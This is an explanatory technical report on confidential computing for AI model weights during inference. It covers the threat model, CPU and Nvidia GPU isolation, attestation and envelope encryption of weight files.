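# Protecting AI Model Weights in Use with Confidential Computing

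## Why weights are exposed while a model runs

Confidential computing is a set of hardware techniques that keep data secret while a computer is working on it, even from the people who run the computer. In AI, it can hide what users type from the companies that process it and protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

A language model is a fixed series of arithmetic operations, most of them matrix multiplications, and the weights are the entries of the matrices. Training sets their values, which then stay the same from one request to the next. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Developers commonly store each weight in two bytes, so a trillion weights take up about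 two terabytes, which fits on a single portable drive.

Anyone who has a model's weights and knows its architecture, meaning the order and layout of the operations, can run the model without its developer. A thief thus gets the result of the training without paying for it. A company that serves its model over the internet can log requests, filter them and close accounts, but it can't do any of this for a copy on someone else's hardware. The thief can also retrain the copy to remove any refusals the developer trained into it. Because the original stays in place, the developer may not notice the theft, and it has no way to take the copy back. How much this matters depends on what the model can do. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, points to the five security levels for weights defined by RAND, a US research institute. RAND recommends the top two for models with dangerous capabilities.

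### From the disk to the chip

Ordinary encryption protects model weights in storage and in transit, but not while the model runs. On a disk or in a cloud storage bucket (data at rest), the developer keeps the weight file encrypted, so a thief who copies it can't read it without the key. Protocols such as TLS, which also secures web pages, encrypt the weights as they move between machines (data in transit). But the model's calculations need the actual values, so the server fetches the encrypted file, obtains the key, decrypts the weights in its memory and copies them to the memory of its GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation. The weights stay readable there for as long as the server accepts requests, which may be weeks.

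While a model runs, its weights are data in use, and on a normal server whoever controls the underlying software can read them. The host operating system can read the memory of its programs. The hypervisor, the software that divides one physical server into several virtual machines, can read each virtual machine's memory. A GPU's driver can copy the GPU's memory back to the host. An administrator with this access needs no exploit to copy the weights, because saving a running machine's memory to a file is routine maintenance.

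How the server uses the weights while the model runs largely determines the overhead of protecting them. The server first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and then processes the request in two phases. In prefill, it runs the whole prompt through the model in parallel. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) puts a typical prompt at hundreds to thousands of tokens. In decode, the server produces the answer one token at a time, and each new token takes another pass through the weights. For every token, each layer of the model also computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which it uses when processing all later tokens. The server stores them in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with the conversation, and because it derives from the user's text, keeping it secret protects the user more than the developer.

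Decode speed is limited mainly by how fast the GPU can read the model's weights from memory, not by arithmetic. Llama-3-8B, an openly released model from Meta, has eight billion weights, which take up 16 gigabytes. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, reads its memory at about two terabytes per second, so reading all the weights once takes at least eight milliseconds. With a single user, most of the chip is idle during that time. Servers therefore process requests from many users in a batch, using each weight for all of them after reading it from memory. In prefill, the many tokens of one prompt already share each weight in this way, so the limit is usually arithmetic.

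Large models also don't fit on a single GPU. Two terabytes of weights would fill 25 Nvidia H100s, which hold 80 gigabytes each, with no room left for caches. Under tensor parallelism, a common way to divide a model among the GPUs of one server, each GPU holds a slice of every layer and computes part of the result. At every layer, the GPUs must exchange these parts over fast links between the chips before they can continue. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the accelerator as one device and leave aside the security of these links, which is a large omission for a model of the size they consider.

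### Computing without decrypting

In principle, a server could run a model without decrypting anything. Under homomorphic encryption, arithmetic on encrypted numbers yields an encrypted result that only the holder of the key can read. The method has become much faster but is still far too slow. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports taking 25.3 seconds on eight H100s to prefill 128 encrypted tokens with Llama-3-8B. Yu and colleagues put decode at 5.2 to 6.8 minutes per token on one A100, roughly 40,000 to 50,000 times the eight milliseconds above. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports 33 seconds per token for the similar Llama-2-7B, but with eight GPUs and only the last 128 of 4,096 prompt tokens encrypted. *SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also finds encrypted inference about four orders of magnitude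 slower than normal inference. None of the 20 working systems it counts runs a model above eight billion parameters.

These systems also exist to hide prompts, which makes them harder to use for protecting weights. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, leave the weights unencrypted on the server and say that they do not protect them. Hiding the weights from the operator as well would mean multiplying encrypted numbers by encrypted numbers almost everywhere, which Park and colleagues describe as much more computationally demanding than multiplying encrypted numbers by plain ones. The published speeds are therefore probably faster than the method could achieve if it also protected the weights.

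### Three parties, two secrets

So the weights have to be decrypted on the machine that runs the model, and that machine often doesn't belong to the developer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties. The model owner is usually the company that trained the model, but it can also be a firm that has adapted someone else's model with its own data. The user supplies the prompt and receives the answer. The operator, in most cases a cloud provider, runs the physical servers and their host software. Some operators rent out virtual machines and GPUs on which the model owner builds its own service, and some sell access to finished models, as Amazon does with Bedrock and Google with Vertex AI.

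The model owner wants to hide the weights and architecture from the user and the operator. The user wants to hide prompts and answers from the operator and the model owner. The operator has no secrets to protect, but it wants to be able to assure the other two that it cannot read theirs.

In practice, one party can hold two of these roles. When a developer installs its model on a customer's premises, the user is also the operator, so the party that must not learn the weights controls physical access to the servers. If the developer runs the model in its own data centre, it is both model owner and operator, and the remaining threats are intruders and disloyal employees.

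Weights and user data need separate protection, and a system may protect either or both. If a user's encrypted connection ends at the operator's front end, which passes the text on to a protected server, the operator can read every prompt but still not see the weights. A service that runs an openly published model has only the prompts to protect. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (Anthropic, 2025) sketches a design in which user text must be unencrypted on two servers, the one that receives requests and the one that runs the model. The weights are unencrypted only on the second server. They can stay encrypted until a small loading program decrypts them, and they never leave that server. Anthropic described this as early research and did not predict which features would come of it.

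The two aims also differ in who has to check the software. To protect weights, the model owner must be satisfied with the program that decrypts them. Protecting prompts from the model owner also requires that users, or somebody they trust, can inspect the program. Otherwise they have only the model owner's word for what happens to their text.

### The trusted execution environment

Both jobs use a trusted execution environment (TEE), which many sources call an enclave. A TEE is an area of the machine that runs a program and blocks access by the operator's own software. It can be as small as one process or as large as a whole virtual machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic define it by three properties.

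First, the hardware isolates its memory even from the host operating system's kernel, which can normally read everything. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, an entry in a security guide, describes the usual mechanism, in which an encryption engine encrypts data before it enters memory and decrypts it only when the computation needs it. Someone who copies the memory from outside gets ciphertext.

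Second, nobody outside can debug what runs inside. Developers use breakpoints to stop a program at a chosen instruction and inspect the values it is handling, and they use traces and performance counters to record what it does. Isolated memory would be of little use if these tools worked across the boundary.

Third, the TEE supports attestation, which means it can produce a signed report of the software it has loaded. The model owner checks this report remotely before releasing the key to the weights. Isolation would be worth little without this check, because the operator could pass off an ordinary virtual machine as a TEE and receive the key.

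In the threat model behind these properties, Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker has complete control over everything outside the TEE, including the host, the network and the storage buckets that hold the encrypted weights. The assumption is the same whether the attacker is the operator, one of its employees, or an intruder with an administrator's password. The Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body for this technology, covers all of them with the phrase "owner/operator/pwner of a platform", where "pwner" is hacker slang for someone who has taken over a machine.

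The Consortium's stated goal, which the white paper adopts, is to make the attack economically or logically unviable while the program runs, rather than impossible. This goal does not define how much money and skill an attack must require, and a state that wants a particular model may judge what is economical differently than a criminal does.

Descriptions of confidential computing differ most on how well it withstands physical access. The RAND guide repeats a sales claim by Vaultody, a digital asset custodian, that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof against such access, but this is not RAND's own finding. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list physical attacks among the technology's inherent risks. They name the cold boot attack, in which someone cuts the power and reads the data left in the memory chips.

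Confidential computing does not protect availability. The white paper covers only threats to the confidentiality of data in the TEE and the integrity of its code. A TEE could hardly guarantee availability, since whoever controls the power supply and the network can always switch the machine off. This gap is tolerable for weights because taking a server down does not reveal them.

With a TEE, the model owner no longer has to trust the operator's staff and host software, but still has to trust the chip maker, the firmware and the program inside the TEE, together known as the trusted computing base. That program must be able to decrypt the weights to run the model, so a bug in it can leak them despite the TEE's isolation.

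### Routes to the weights that stay open

A thief will look for the copy of the weights that is easiest to steal, which may well not be the one on the inference server. Training normally takes place outside any TEE, so by the time a model is ready for use, its weights already exist unencrypted on the developer's storage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic offer two remedies. The developer can harden the training servers as best it can and destroy the unencrypted weights as soon as it has an encrypted version, or it can run the final stages of training inside a TEE as well. The first is awkward for a company that wants to keep developing the model, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not cover the design of the second. They also note that an insecure backup may expose the weights however well the inference server protects them.

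The developer's own staff are another source of exposure. Some need access to the weights for their work. Others never touch the weights but administer the key management service, which holds the decryption keys and controls who may use them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack on Amazon's cloud in which an attacker takes over the developer's administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, finds their key, and gains the right to decrypt them with a simple edit to the access policy. None of these steps involves the TEE. A bribed or blackmailed employee could take the same steps without breaking in. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping weights out of the direct reach of even the company that owns them, from the start of training onward.

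A thief can also steal encrypted weights and store them until the key leaks or until advances in codebreaking or quantum computing make it possible to decrypt them. The white paper lists this risk as "harvest now, decrypt later". The seriousness of the risk depends on how long the model stays valuable, since a model decrypted in fifteen years may no longer be useful to anyone.

The last route is through the model's ordinary interface. Anyone who may use a model can collect its answers to many questions and train another model on them. The imitation has different weights and usually performs worse outside the areas that the questions covered, but it will be good enough for some buyers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that confidentiality also calls for defences against attempts to reverse-engineer a deployed model and extract its weights. Hardware isolation does not provide this defence, because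 even a TEE that works perfectly still sends the model's answers to the user. To slow imitation, the developer has to limit accounts and the volume of requests at the interface.

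## How a CPU and a GPU are isolated from the machine's operator

The weights reach the inference server as an encrypted file and must end up unencrypted in its GPUs' memory. On the way they pass through the server's main memory, through a shared area that the operator can read, and over PCIe, the connection between the processor and the GPU. Intel and AMD protect the start of this route by isolating a virtual machine on the processor, and Nvidia protects the rest by extending that isolation to the GPU. Nvidia's confidential mode needs Intel's or AMD's isolation because the driver that controls the GPU and sends it the weights runs on the processor.

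### The confidential virtual machine

A confidential virtual machine is a virtual machine, with its own operating system, that runs as a TEE. The operator's hypervisor still starts it, assigns it memory and processor time, and carries its disk and network traffic. The operator therefore handles the weight file on its way in, but the file is encrypted and the operator doesn't have the key. Nvidia's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes a design in which the virtual machine fetches the model files itself and unpacks them only in its own protected memory. A key service releases the decryption key after checking the machine.

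Once the virtual machine has decrypted the file, the weights are in its private memory, where the processor encrypts them again. Only the processor and the software inside the virtual machine can read the weights there. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) explains that each confidential virtual machine has a temporary key. The encryption engine is in the memory controller, the part of the processor that reads and writes the memory chips, and the hypervisor never gets the key. However, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, which some physical attacks exploit.

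Encryption alone would not isolate the virtual machine, because the hypervisor also decides where the virtual machine's data is stored in physical memory. The hypervisor manages memory in pages, usually of four kilobytes, and keeps tables that translate the virtual machine's addresses into physical ones. A hostile hypervisor could overwrite an encrypted page with an older copy. The processor would decrypt it normally because the key and address would be the same, and the virtual machine would continue with outdated data. To prevent this, the processor needs a record of who owns each page and must enforce it against the hypervisor.

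AMD's version is SEV-SNP, short for Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging. It leaves the translation tables with the hypervisor but adds a table that records which virtual machine owns each page and the address the page should have in that machine's memory. If the hypervisor tries to write to a virtual machine's private page, it triggers a fault. If the hypervisor reassigns a page, the virtual machine must accept the change before it can use the page. A small separate processor on the same chip manages the encryption keys.

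Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) instead places a piece of Intel-signed software, the TDX module, between the hypervisor and the virtual machine. The module runs in a processor mode that the hypervisor can't enter, and it controls the translation tables for private pages. The hypervisor has to call the module to add or remove a page, and the module checks its own ownership records first. Both companies give the model owner much the same guarantee, but AMD's relies on its ownership table and security firmware, while Intel's relies on the TDX module.

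SGX (Software Guard Extensions), an older Intel technology, protects part of a single process, called an enclave. The operating system stays outside the enclave, so the model owner has much less software to trust than with a whole virtual machine. But developers have to split up or adapt their programs, because code in the enclave can't call the operating system directly. In the first versions, all enclaves on a machine had to share 128 megabytes of memory, less than one percent of what Llama-3-8B needs. Later server chips raised the limit to hundreds of gigabytes, but they dropped the tree of counters that had let early chips detect when data in memory was replaced with an older copy. Nvidia's confidential mode works only with a confidential virtual machine, so SGX isn't an option for weights on an Nvidia GPU.

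Nvidia has loosened one of its requirements for the processor. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) listed SEV-SNP as a condition for using AMD processors. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) requires only SEV and recommends Secure Nested Paging (SNP) against attacks on memory integrity. A model owner who distrusts the operator should treat the recommendation as a requirement, because without SNP's page ownership checks the hypervisor can rearrange or replace the virtual machine's memory.

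### Why the GPU needs its own protection

Most devices fetch data from main memory without involving the processor. A confidential virtual machine blocks them from its private pages, because the operator may control the device. This hardly matters for a disk or a network card, since the virtual machine encrypts the data before handing it over and the device only has to store or send the ciphertext. A GPU has to calculate with the data, so it needs a key to decrypt it.

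On an ordinary server, the host's software can also access the GPU's control registers and memory as ranges of addresses, so an administrator can read and change both. Encrypting the weights on the way to such a GPU would not protect them, because the operator could copy them after they arrived. Nvidia therefore had to block the host's access to the GPU as well as encrypt the connection.

Nvidia first offered confidential computing on a GPU with the H100, a data-centre GPU of its Hopper generation, and opened the feature to early users in July 2023. The company has published overviews, patents and part of the driver code, but most of the firmware is closed. Gu and colleagues, who work at IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed the design from outside. They used a server with two AMD processors and eight H100s, but could assign only one H100 to a confidential virtual machine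 because their platform did not support more. They modified the open parts of Nvidia's driver to record its exchanges with the GPU, altered the libraries that the closed parts use, and compared the results with the patents. This method shows what enters and leaves the GPU, but they often had to infer what happens inside it.

### Nvidia's security processors

Besides its arithmetic units, the H100 contains small processors that start, manage and secure the chip. Gu and colleagues identify three that matter most for confidential mode.

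The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts early in the boot sequence and checks the firmware of the GPU System Processor (GSP) before letting it run.

The GSP then initialises the GPU, allocates its resources and carries out control commands from Nvidia's driver in the virtual machine. It can encrypt and decrypt in hardware, and it negotiates the keys that protect all further traffic.

The Secure Processor (SEC2) handles most of the tasks specific to confidential mode. According to the patents and the recorded traffic, it sets up the closed region of GPU memory, switches the chip into confidential mode and produces the signed report that proves the GPU's identity and state. It also verifies signed commands, wipes memory that the driver has freed and decrypts incoming data, though unlike the GSP it can't encrypt.

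Nvidia's accounts of this division of labour differ. In a 2023 talk, its engineers said that the FSP sets up confidential mode and attests the GPU, but in the patents SEC2 does both. Gu and colleagues consider the difference irrelevant to security, because the model owner has to trust both processors anyway. That is true if both run sound firmware, but the conflicting accounts also prevent an outside expert from establishing which code performs two of the most sensitive tasks on the chip.

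Copy engines, the fourth component the weights pass through, move data in and out of GPU memory. Every GPU has them, but the H100's can also encrypt and decrypt the data they move.

### From power-on to session keys

The operator's hypervisor switches on the GPU's confidential mode, either over PCIe or through the management controller on the motherboard. Because the operator controls a protection meant to guard against the operator, the model owner has to verify remotely that it is on. The setting takes effect only after the GPU is reset. According to Nertney, a lock blocks access to the GPU's memory during the reset until the firmware has erased it, so nobody can read what an earlier user left there. The firmware also turns on the firewall that keeps the host out.

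The security processors then start in a chain, each checking the next. The FSP's boot ROM, whose code cannot be changed after manufacture, checks the FSP's firmware. On some boards, a separate chip checks that firmware first. The driver in the virtual machine then places the GSP's firmware in unprotected memory and sends the FSP its address, along with hashes and signatures. The FSP copies the first part of this firmware and runs it only if Nvidia's signature is valid. That part then loads and checks the larger program that manages the GPU. According to a forum post by an Nvidia engineer, which Gu and colleagues cite, the GSP starts SEC2 afterwards. The driver code suggests that on the newer Blackwell chips SEC2 can start the GSP instead.

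The firmware passes through memory that the operator can write to, and its signatures prevent tampering there. The operator could still load a genuine but outdated version with a known flaw, so the GPU also reports which versions it is running. The model owner, or a service the owner trusts, has to compare these with a list of acceptable versions.

When the GSP is ready, the driver opens a session with it under the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating hardware components and agreeing on keys. In a Diffie-Hellman exchange, each side picks a secret number and sends the other a value computed from it, and both can then calculate the same shared secret. The operator sees both values but can't feasibly calculate the secret from them. The operator could still try to intercept the messages and run a separate exchange with each side, so the driver also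 has to check the GPU's certificate.

The driver and the GPU derive all their working keys from this one secret. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys: six for traffic with the GSP, six for SEC2 and 32 for the copy engines. An H100 in confidential mode uses eight logical copy engines, and each has four keys, one per direction for the operating system's driver and one per direction for ordinary programs. An attacker who obtained the shared secret could expose all of this traffic, not just the one kind protected by a single key.

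Under their threat model, the operator may also detach a GPU from one virtual machine and attach it to another while the weights are still in its memory. This doesn't expose the weights because, according to Nertney, the GPU won't start a second SPDM session until it has gone through another reset, which destroys the old keys and erases the memory. Nvidia's driver usually shuts down when no program is using the GPU. In confidential mode, that would end the session and require another reset, so developers have to run a background program in the virtual machine to keep the driver loaded.

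### The closed region of GPU memory

In confidential mode, most of the GPU's memory becomes what Nvidia calls the compute protected region. The firewall blocks the host from this region and from most control registers. A small part of the memory stays open for exchanging encrypted data.

Gu and colleagues tested the register firewall as a hostile operator would. They read the whole 16-megabyte register range of an H100 four bytes at a time, first with confidential mode off and then with it on, making about 4.2 million reads each time. With the mode off, 7.94 percent of the reads returned a value. With it on, 99.78 percent returned zero, and 1,042 reads, or 0.02 percent, returned something other than zero or an error code. Nvidia leaves some registers open so that the operator can manage the hardware, but it has not published what they do. Gu and colleagues therefore could not tell whether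 any of the 1,042 is dangerous, and they ask Nvidia to explain them.

A second rule stops data from leaking out of the protected region. Once one of the GPU's compute engines has accessed protected memory, it can't access any other memory, and an attempt to do so triggers a fault. A program on the GPU therefore can't simply write the weights to unprotected memory. The copy engines can move data in and out of the region, but they encrypt whatever leaves and decrypt and check whatever enters.

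In confidential mode, the GPU also restricts access through its maintenance and testing interfaces. Technicians can normally use a server's management controller to access everything in the server, even when the main processor is off. The GPU gives this controller only general information about the GPU's health. It also disables JTAG, an interface for testing chips, and the performance counters, from which an observer could infer what the chip is calculating. Developers who need the counters can use a separate mode that keeps both encryption and the counters on. A GPU in this mode fails attestation, according to Nvidia's release notes (2025), so a model owner who checks will notice.

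These protections do not hide the weights from the virtual machine. The virtual machine's driver configures the GPU and holds the session keys, and Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker who takes over the virtual machine has effectively also taken over the GPU.

### Through the bounce buffer

The virtual machine and the GPU can now encrypt messages to each other, but neither can access the other's protected memory. They exchange these messages through a bounce buffer, a piece of main memory that the virtual machine has marked as shared. The operator can read and overwrite the buffer at any time.

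To load the weights, the driver reads a portion of them from the virtual machine's private memory, encrypts it with a session key and writes the ciphertext to the bounce buffer. A copy engine fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, decrypts it, checks that nobody has altered it and places the decrypted weights in the protected region. Results travel back the same way. The operator can copy the entire encrypted model from the bounce buffer and see how much data moves and when.

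The encryption method is AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. It combines the key with an initialization vector, a number that changes with every message, so identical blocks of weights produce different ciphertexts. It also adds a tag that the receiver recomputes, and the tags won't match if someone has changed even one bit. Each side keeps its own count of messages instead of relying on a number from the sender. If the operator records a message and resends it later, the check fails because the receiver's count has increased.

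The two sides must never use the same number twice with the same key, so they need a new key before the numbers run out. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe automatic key replacement as part of Nvidia's software, but the release notes from the same month list it as unsupported on Blackwell GPUs and in the mode that joins eight Hopper GPUs. In that mode, the application crashes when the numbers run out, and the customer has to shut down and restart the virtual machine to get new keys. No server could use up the full 96-bit range, so the warning about running out suggests that only part of the range counts messages.

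Outsiders have only indirect evidence that the weights themselves take this route. The program interface that moves them, part of Nvidia's CUDA platform, is closed, and Gu and colleagues call their account of it reasoned speculation. They did observe the CUDA driver fetching keys for the copy engines and calling a standard encryption library. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) moved 8.25 gibibytes from a newer GPU, the B200, to the processor and counted 17,505 calls to the library's decryption function, covering 8.44 gibibytes. The near match is good evidence that the software decrypts all bulk data on this path. Weights move through the same machinery in the other direction, from the processor to the GPU.

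Commands need protection too, because an operator who could send commands to the GPU might have it copy the weights out. Normally the GPU reads its commands from a queue in main memory. In confidential mode, the driver for shared memory management first sends SEC2 fixed commands, which are signed but not encrypted because they contain no secrets. SEC2 verifies them and uses them to set up 16 launch channels whose queues lie inside the protected region. From then on, the driver encrypts each new command and places it in the bounce buffer. A fixed instruction in one of the channels copies the command into protected memory and decrypts it, and the GPU executes it from there. Gu and colleagues could trace this procedure because the driver's code is open. For the commands that start the model's own calculations, they could again only infer a similar procedure.

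### Plain weights in GPU memory

Sources disagree on whether the weights are encrypted while in the GPU's memory. Gu and colleagues write that code and data must be in plaintext there while the GPU is working. Asad and Grunseid write that weights stay encrypted the whole time, including in GPU memory.

Nertney's white paper for Nvidia says that the H100's GPU memory "is not encrypted" and that the compute engines work on unencrypted data there. It gives this as the reason why confidential mode does not slow down memory access. Asad and Grunseid, who measured performance and took the security as given, also list only copies over PCIe, commands, and traffic between GPUs as encrypted. The confusion about whether GPU memory is encrypted may come from Nvidia, since both of its white papers mention keys that encrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories".

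Nvidia leaves the H100's memory unencrypted because of where it is located. A server's main memory sits on removable modules, and an attacker can insert a probe between a module and its socket. The H100's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits in the same sealed package as the GPU chip, with no socket or exposed wiring between them. Nertney considers it secure against common physical tools. Gu and colleagues note that reading it directly would require opening the package and probing tiny connections while the chip was running, with a high chance of destroying the chip. Nvidia excludes such sophisticated physical attacks from its threat model.

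Asad and Grunseid tested the B200, a newer chip, so the statement about the H100 does not strictly refute them. The 2025 white paper covers both generations but omits the remark about unencrypted memory, along with the performance section that contained it. According to Nvidia's release notes, memory traffic is encrypted on the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU whose memory chips sit outside the package. The notes contain no such statement about the B200, which has its memory in the package. The B200 therefore probably holds the weights in plaintext, like the H100.

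Access rules and physical packaging, not encryption, protect the weights in the GPU's memory. A flaw in the firewall or the GPU's firmware could therefore expose unencrypted weights, whereas someone who got past the access rules for a virtual machine's main memory would still need the memory key to decrypt its contents.

### From Hopper to Blackwell and Vera Rubin

The main change from Hopper to Blackwell is that Blackwell also encrypts the data GPUs exchange over NVLink, the links between them, which matters for models that need several GPUs. On Hopper, a confidential virtual machine could at first use only one H100. Nvidia then added a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns all eight GPUs of a server and the four switches between them to one virtual machine. According to Nvidia, this mode has been generally available since CUDA 12.8. It does not encrypt NVLink traffic, so someone who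 could tap the links or switches could read or change the data. Gu and colleagues report that Nvidia left out this encryption for speed.

In an August 2025 Nvidia document, Nertney and Mandakolathur described the encrypted eight-GPU mode for Blackwell as supported. But according to that month's release notes, the software allowed only one B200 per virtual machine, a limit described as temporary. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid were running models on eight B200s with encrypted links. Nvidia lists this feature for the B200 and the newer B300 in a post for developers.

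| GPU and mode | GPUs per virtual machine | Processor to GPU | Between GPUs | GPU's own memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | 1 | Encrypted | Not applicable | Plaintext, in the package |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8 | Encrypted | Plaintext | Plaintext, in the package |
| Blackwell B200 and B300 | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Encrypted | Probably plaintext, in the package |
| RTX PRO 6000 (as of August 2025) | 1 | Encrypted | Not applicable | Encrypted, outside the package |

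Even with eight GPUs, memory limits the size of the model. Asad and Grunseid give the usable memory of a B200 as 183 gigabytes, so eight hold about 1.46 terabytes. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each needs two terabytes and would not fit. Many operators store weights in one byte or less for inference, and at one byte the same model would leave more than 400 gigabytes for caches.

Nvidia also has a reference architecture for confidential containers, meant for customers who run their software in containers, the standard units for deploying programs in data centres. It puts each group of containers into its own small confidential virtual machine. Nvidia says the architecture is generally available.

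Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, began shipping in August 2026, according to the news site HotHardware. Nvidia's *What Is Confidential Computing?* lists it with Hopper and Blackwell as a platform with hardware attestation, but gives no technical details. As of late 2026, outsiders have been able to examine the protections of Hopper and Blackwell, but not those of Vera Rubin.

### Direct access with TDISP

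The bounce buffer is needed because the processor blocks all devices from a confidential virtual machine's private memory. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) would let the virtual machine give a particular GPU access to that memory. Intel's implementation is TDX Connect, and AMD's is SEV-TIO.

When the operator assigns a GPU to the virtual machine, a trusted component on the processor side verifies the GPU's identity and firmware using SPDM. It passes the evidence to the virtual machine, which decides whether to accept the GPU. If it does, hardware at both ends of the PCIe connection encrypts the traffic under a companion standard, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE). The GPU can then read the weights directly from the virtual machine's private memory. The processor's IOMMU, which controls what memory a device can reach, still limits the GPU to the memory of the virtual machine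 it belongs to.

With TDISP, the hardware would encrypt everything that crosses the connection to the GPU. This would simplify the design and remove the shared buffer, the extra copying and the software encryption, which together cause part of the speed loss in confidential mode. Gu and colleagues found six kinds of traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU, each with its own mechanism. Nvidia had to adapt older code to protect each of them separately, which makes it easier to leave something exposed. Even with TDISP, the weights would still be in plaintext in memory of the kind the H100 uses, since the protocol covers only the route to the GPU.

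TDISP needs support from the processor, the GPU, the firmware, the driver and any PCIe switch in between. Nertney and Mandakolathur contradict themselves on whether it was ready in August 2025. They describe it in one passage as an alternative for Blackwell with compatible components, and in another as a future feature. Later evidence supports the second passage. According to release notes cited by Gu and colleagues, Hopper and Blackwell could use only bounce buffers with Nvidia's driver 590. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added initial support for PCIe encryption and device authentication, with more planned for later versions. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid's B200s were still using bounce buffers with driver 595.

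Direct access would also require more trust in the GPU. With bounce buffers, a compromised GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, which Nertney lists as a benefit of the current design, but a compromised GPU admitted under TDISP could. This would add little risk to the weights themselves, because the GPU already holds them in plaintext. But the virtual machine's memory may also contain users' prompts and the key to the encrypted weight file, and a flaw in the GPU's firmware could then expose both.

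## How a server proves itself and receives the decryption key

The confidential virtual machine starts without the key that decrypts the weights. The model owner can't put the key in the machine's disk image, because the operator handles that image and could read it. The owner keeps the key in a key management service (KMS), which sends it only after the server has proved what hardware and software it is running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic published a reference design for this exchange in 2025. Later designs from Nvidia, Red Hat and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) follow much the same order of steps.

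### Encrypting a terabyte of weights

The model owner generates a random data encryption key and encrypts the weight file with it. The KMS then encrypts, or wraps, this data key with a second key that never leaves the KMS. This method is called envelope encryption. The small wrapped key can be stored next to the encrypted weight file in ordinary cloud storage, since neither can be decrypted without the KMS.

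With envelope encryption, the KMS only has to process a small key, not the weights. The owner can also replace the KMS's key without encrypting the weights again, by wrapping the data key under the new one. But if the data key leaks, the owner has to encrypt the whole file under a new data key, and a thief who has the leaked key and the old file can still read the weights.

A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, which is too much to encrypt at once with AES-GCM, the method that also protects traffic to the GPU. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007), NIST's specification of AES-GCM, limits a single encryption to 2^39 − 256 bits, or about 68.7 gigabytes. The owner therefore has to split the file into at least 15 segments and encrypt each separately. At two bytes per weight, the file would need at least 30 segments.

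The limit comes from a 32-bit counter. AES-GCM uses the key, the initialization vector and the counter to produce a series of random-looking 16-byte blocks. It combines each block with 16 bytes of data using exclusive or (XOR), an operation that cancels out when applied twice. The counter has 2^32 values. AES-GCM uses one for the authentication tag and leaves another unused. The remaining 2^32 − 2 values are enough for 68.7 gigabytes of data, at 16 bytes each. Beyond that, the counter would start again and the blocks would repeat.

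Repeated blocks are dangerous because anyone can XOR the two ciphertexts, which cancels the blocks and leaves the XOR of the original data. If a developer encrypts two versions of a model with the same key and initialization vectors, and the older version later leaks, a thief could calculate the newer version without the key. Dworkin therefore allows at most a one in 2^32 chance that a vector ever repeats under the same key, and calls this rule almost as important as keeping the key secret.

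Fifteen segments need only 15 different vectors, but smaller segments reduce loading delays because the server should check a segment's tag before using any of its data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that weights can bring a key closer to its usage limits than most data does, especially if the owner encrypts many models with the same key. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, mentions a limit of 2^32 encryptions, which applies when the vectors are random. With one-megabyte segments, a key would reach this limit after about 4,300 encryptions of the whole terabyte. AWS's KMS avoids the problem by deriving a new key for each encryption.

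NIST is revising the standard. Its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes a wider variant with a 64-bit counter, which would probably remove the need to split even the largest models. As of June 2026, there was no draft text.

A valid tag shows that nobody has altered a segment, but not that the segments belong together. Someone who controls the storage might swap two segments or insert one from an older version encrypted under the same key. To prevent this, the owner can include the model's version and the segment's number in the data the tag covers. AES-GCM can authenticate these labels without encrypting them. The owner can also sign a list of all the parts. Nvidia does this for models it publishes, with one signature covering a hash of every file.

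### From launch to signed report

The operator starts the virtual machine from an image that the model owner has built or approved. According to Nvidia's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, the encrypted weights can be part of this image or come from separate storage. Separate storage lets the owner use one approved image for many models. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes an experimental design that packs the weights into an encrypted and signed container image, so that the usual software distribution tools can also deliver the model.

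During startup, the hardware and boot software measure what they load by computing hashes, short fingerprints that change if even one bit of the input changes. In Nvidia's design, the measurements cover the bootloader, operating system kernel, drivers, inference server and any settings that affect security. Each stage has to measure the next one before starting it. Otherwise, the operator could replace everything after that stage without changing the report.

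The software in the virtual machine then generates a new pair of keys. The private key stays in protected memory. The public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to this server, goes into the attestation report along with the measurements. The processor signs the report, and the chip maker's certificates show that the signing key belongs to a genuine processor. An attacker who extracted such a signing key could forge a report for any program.

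The report's signature covers the public key, so the operator can't substitute another. If the report didn't include the public key, the operator could start the approved program, take its genuine report and send it to the KMS with a public key of its own. The report would pass the KMS's checks, and the KMS would encrypt the data key with the operator's public key.

### Checking the processor and the GPU

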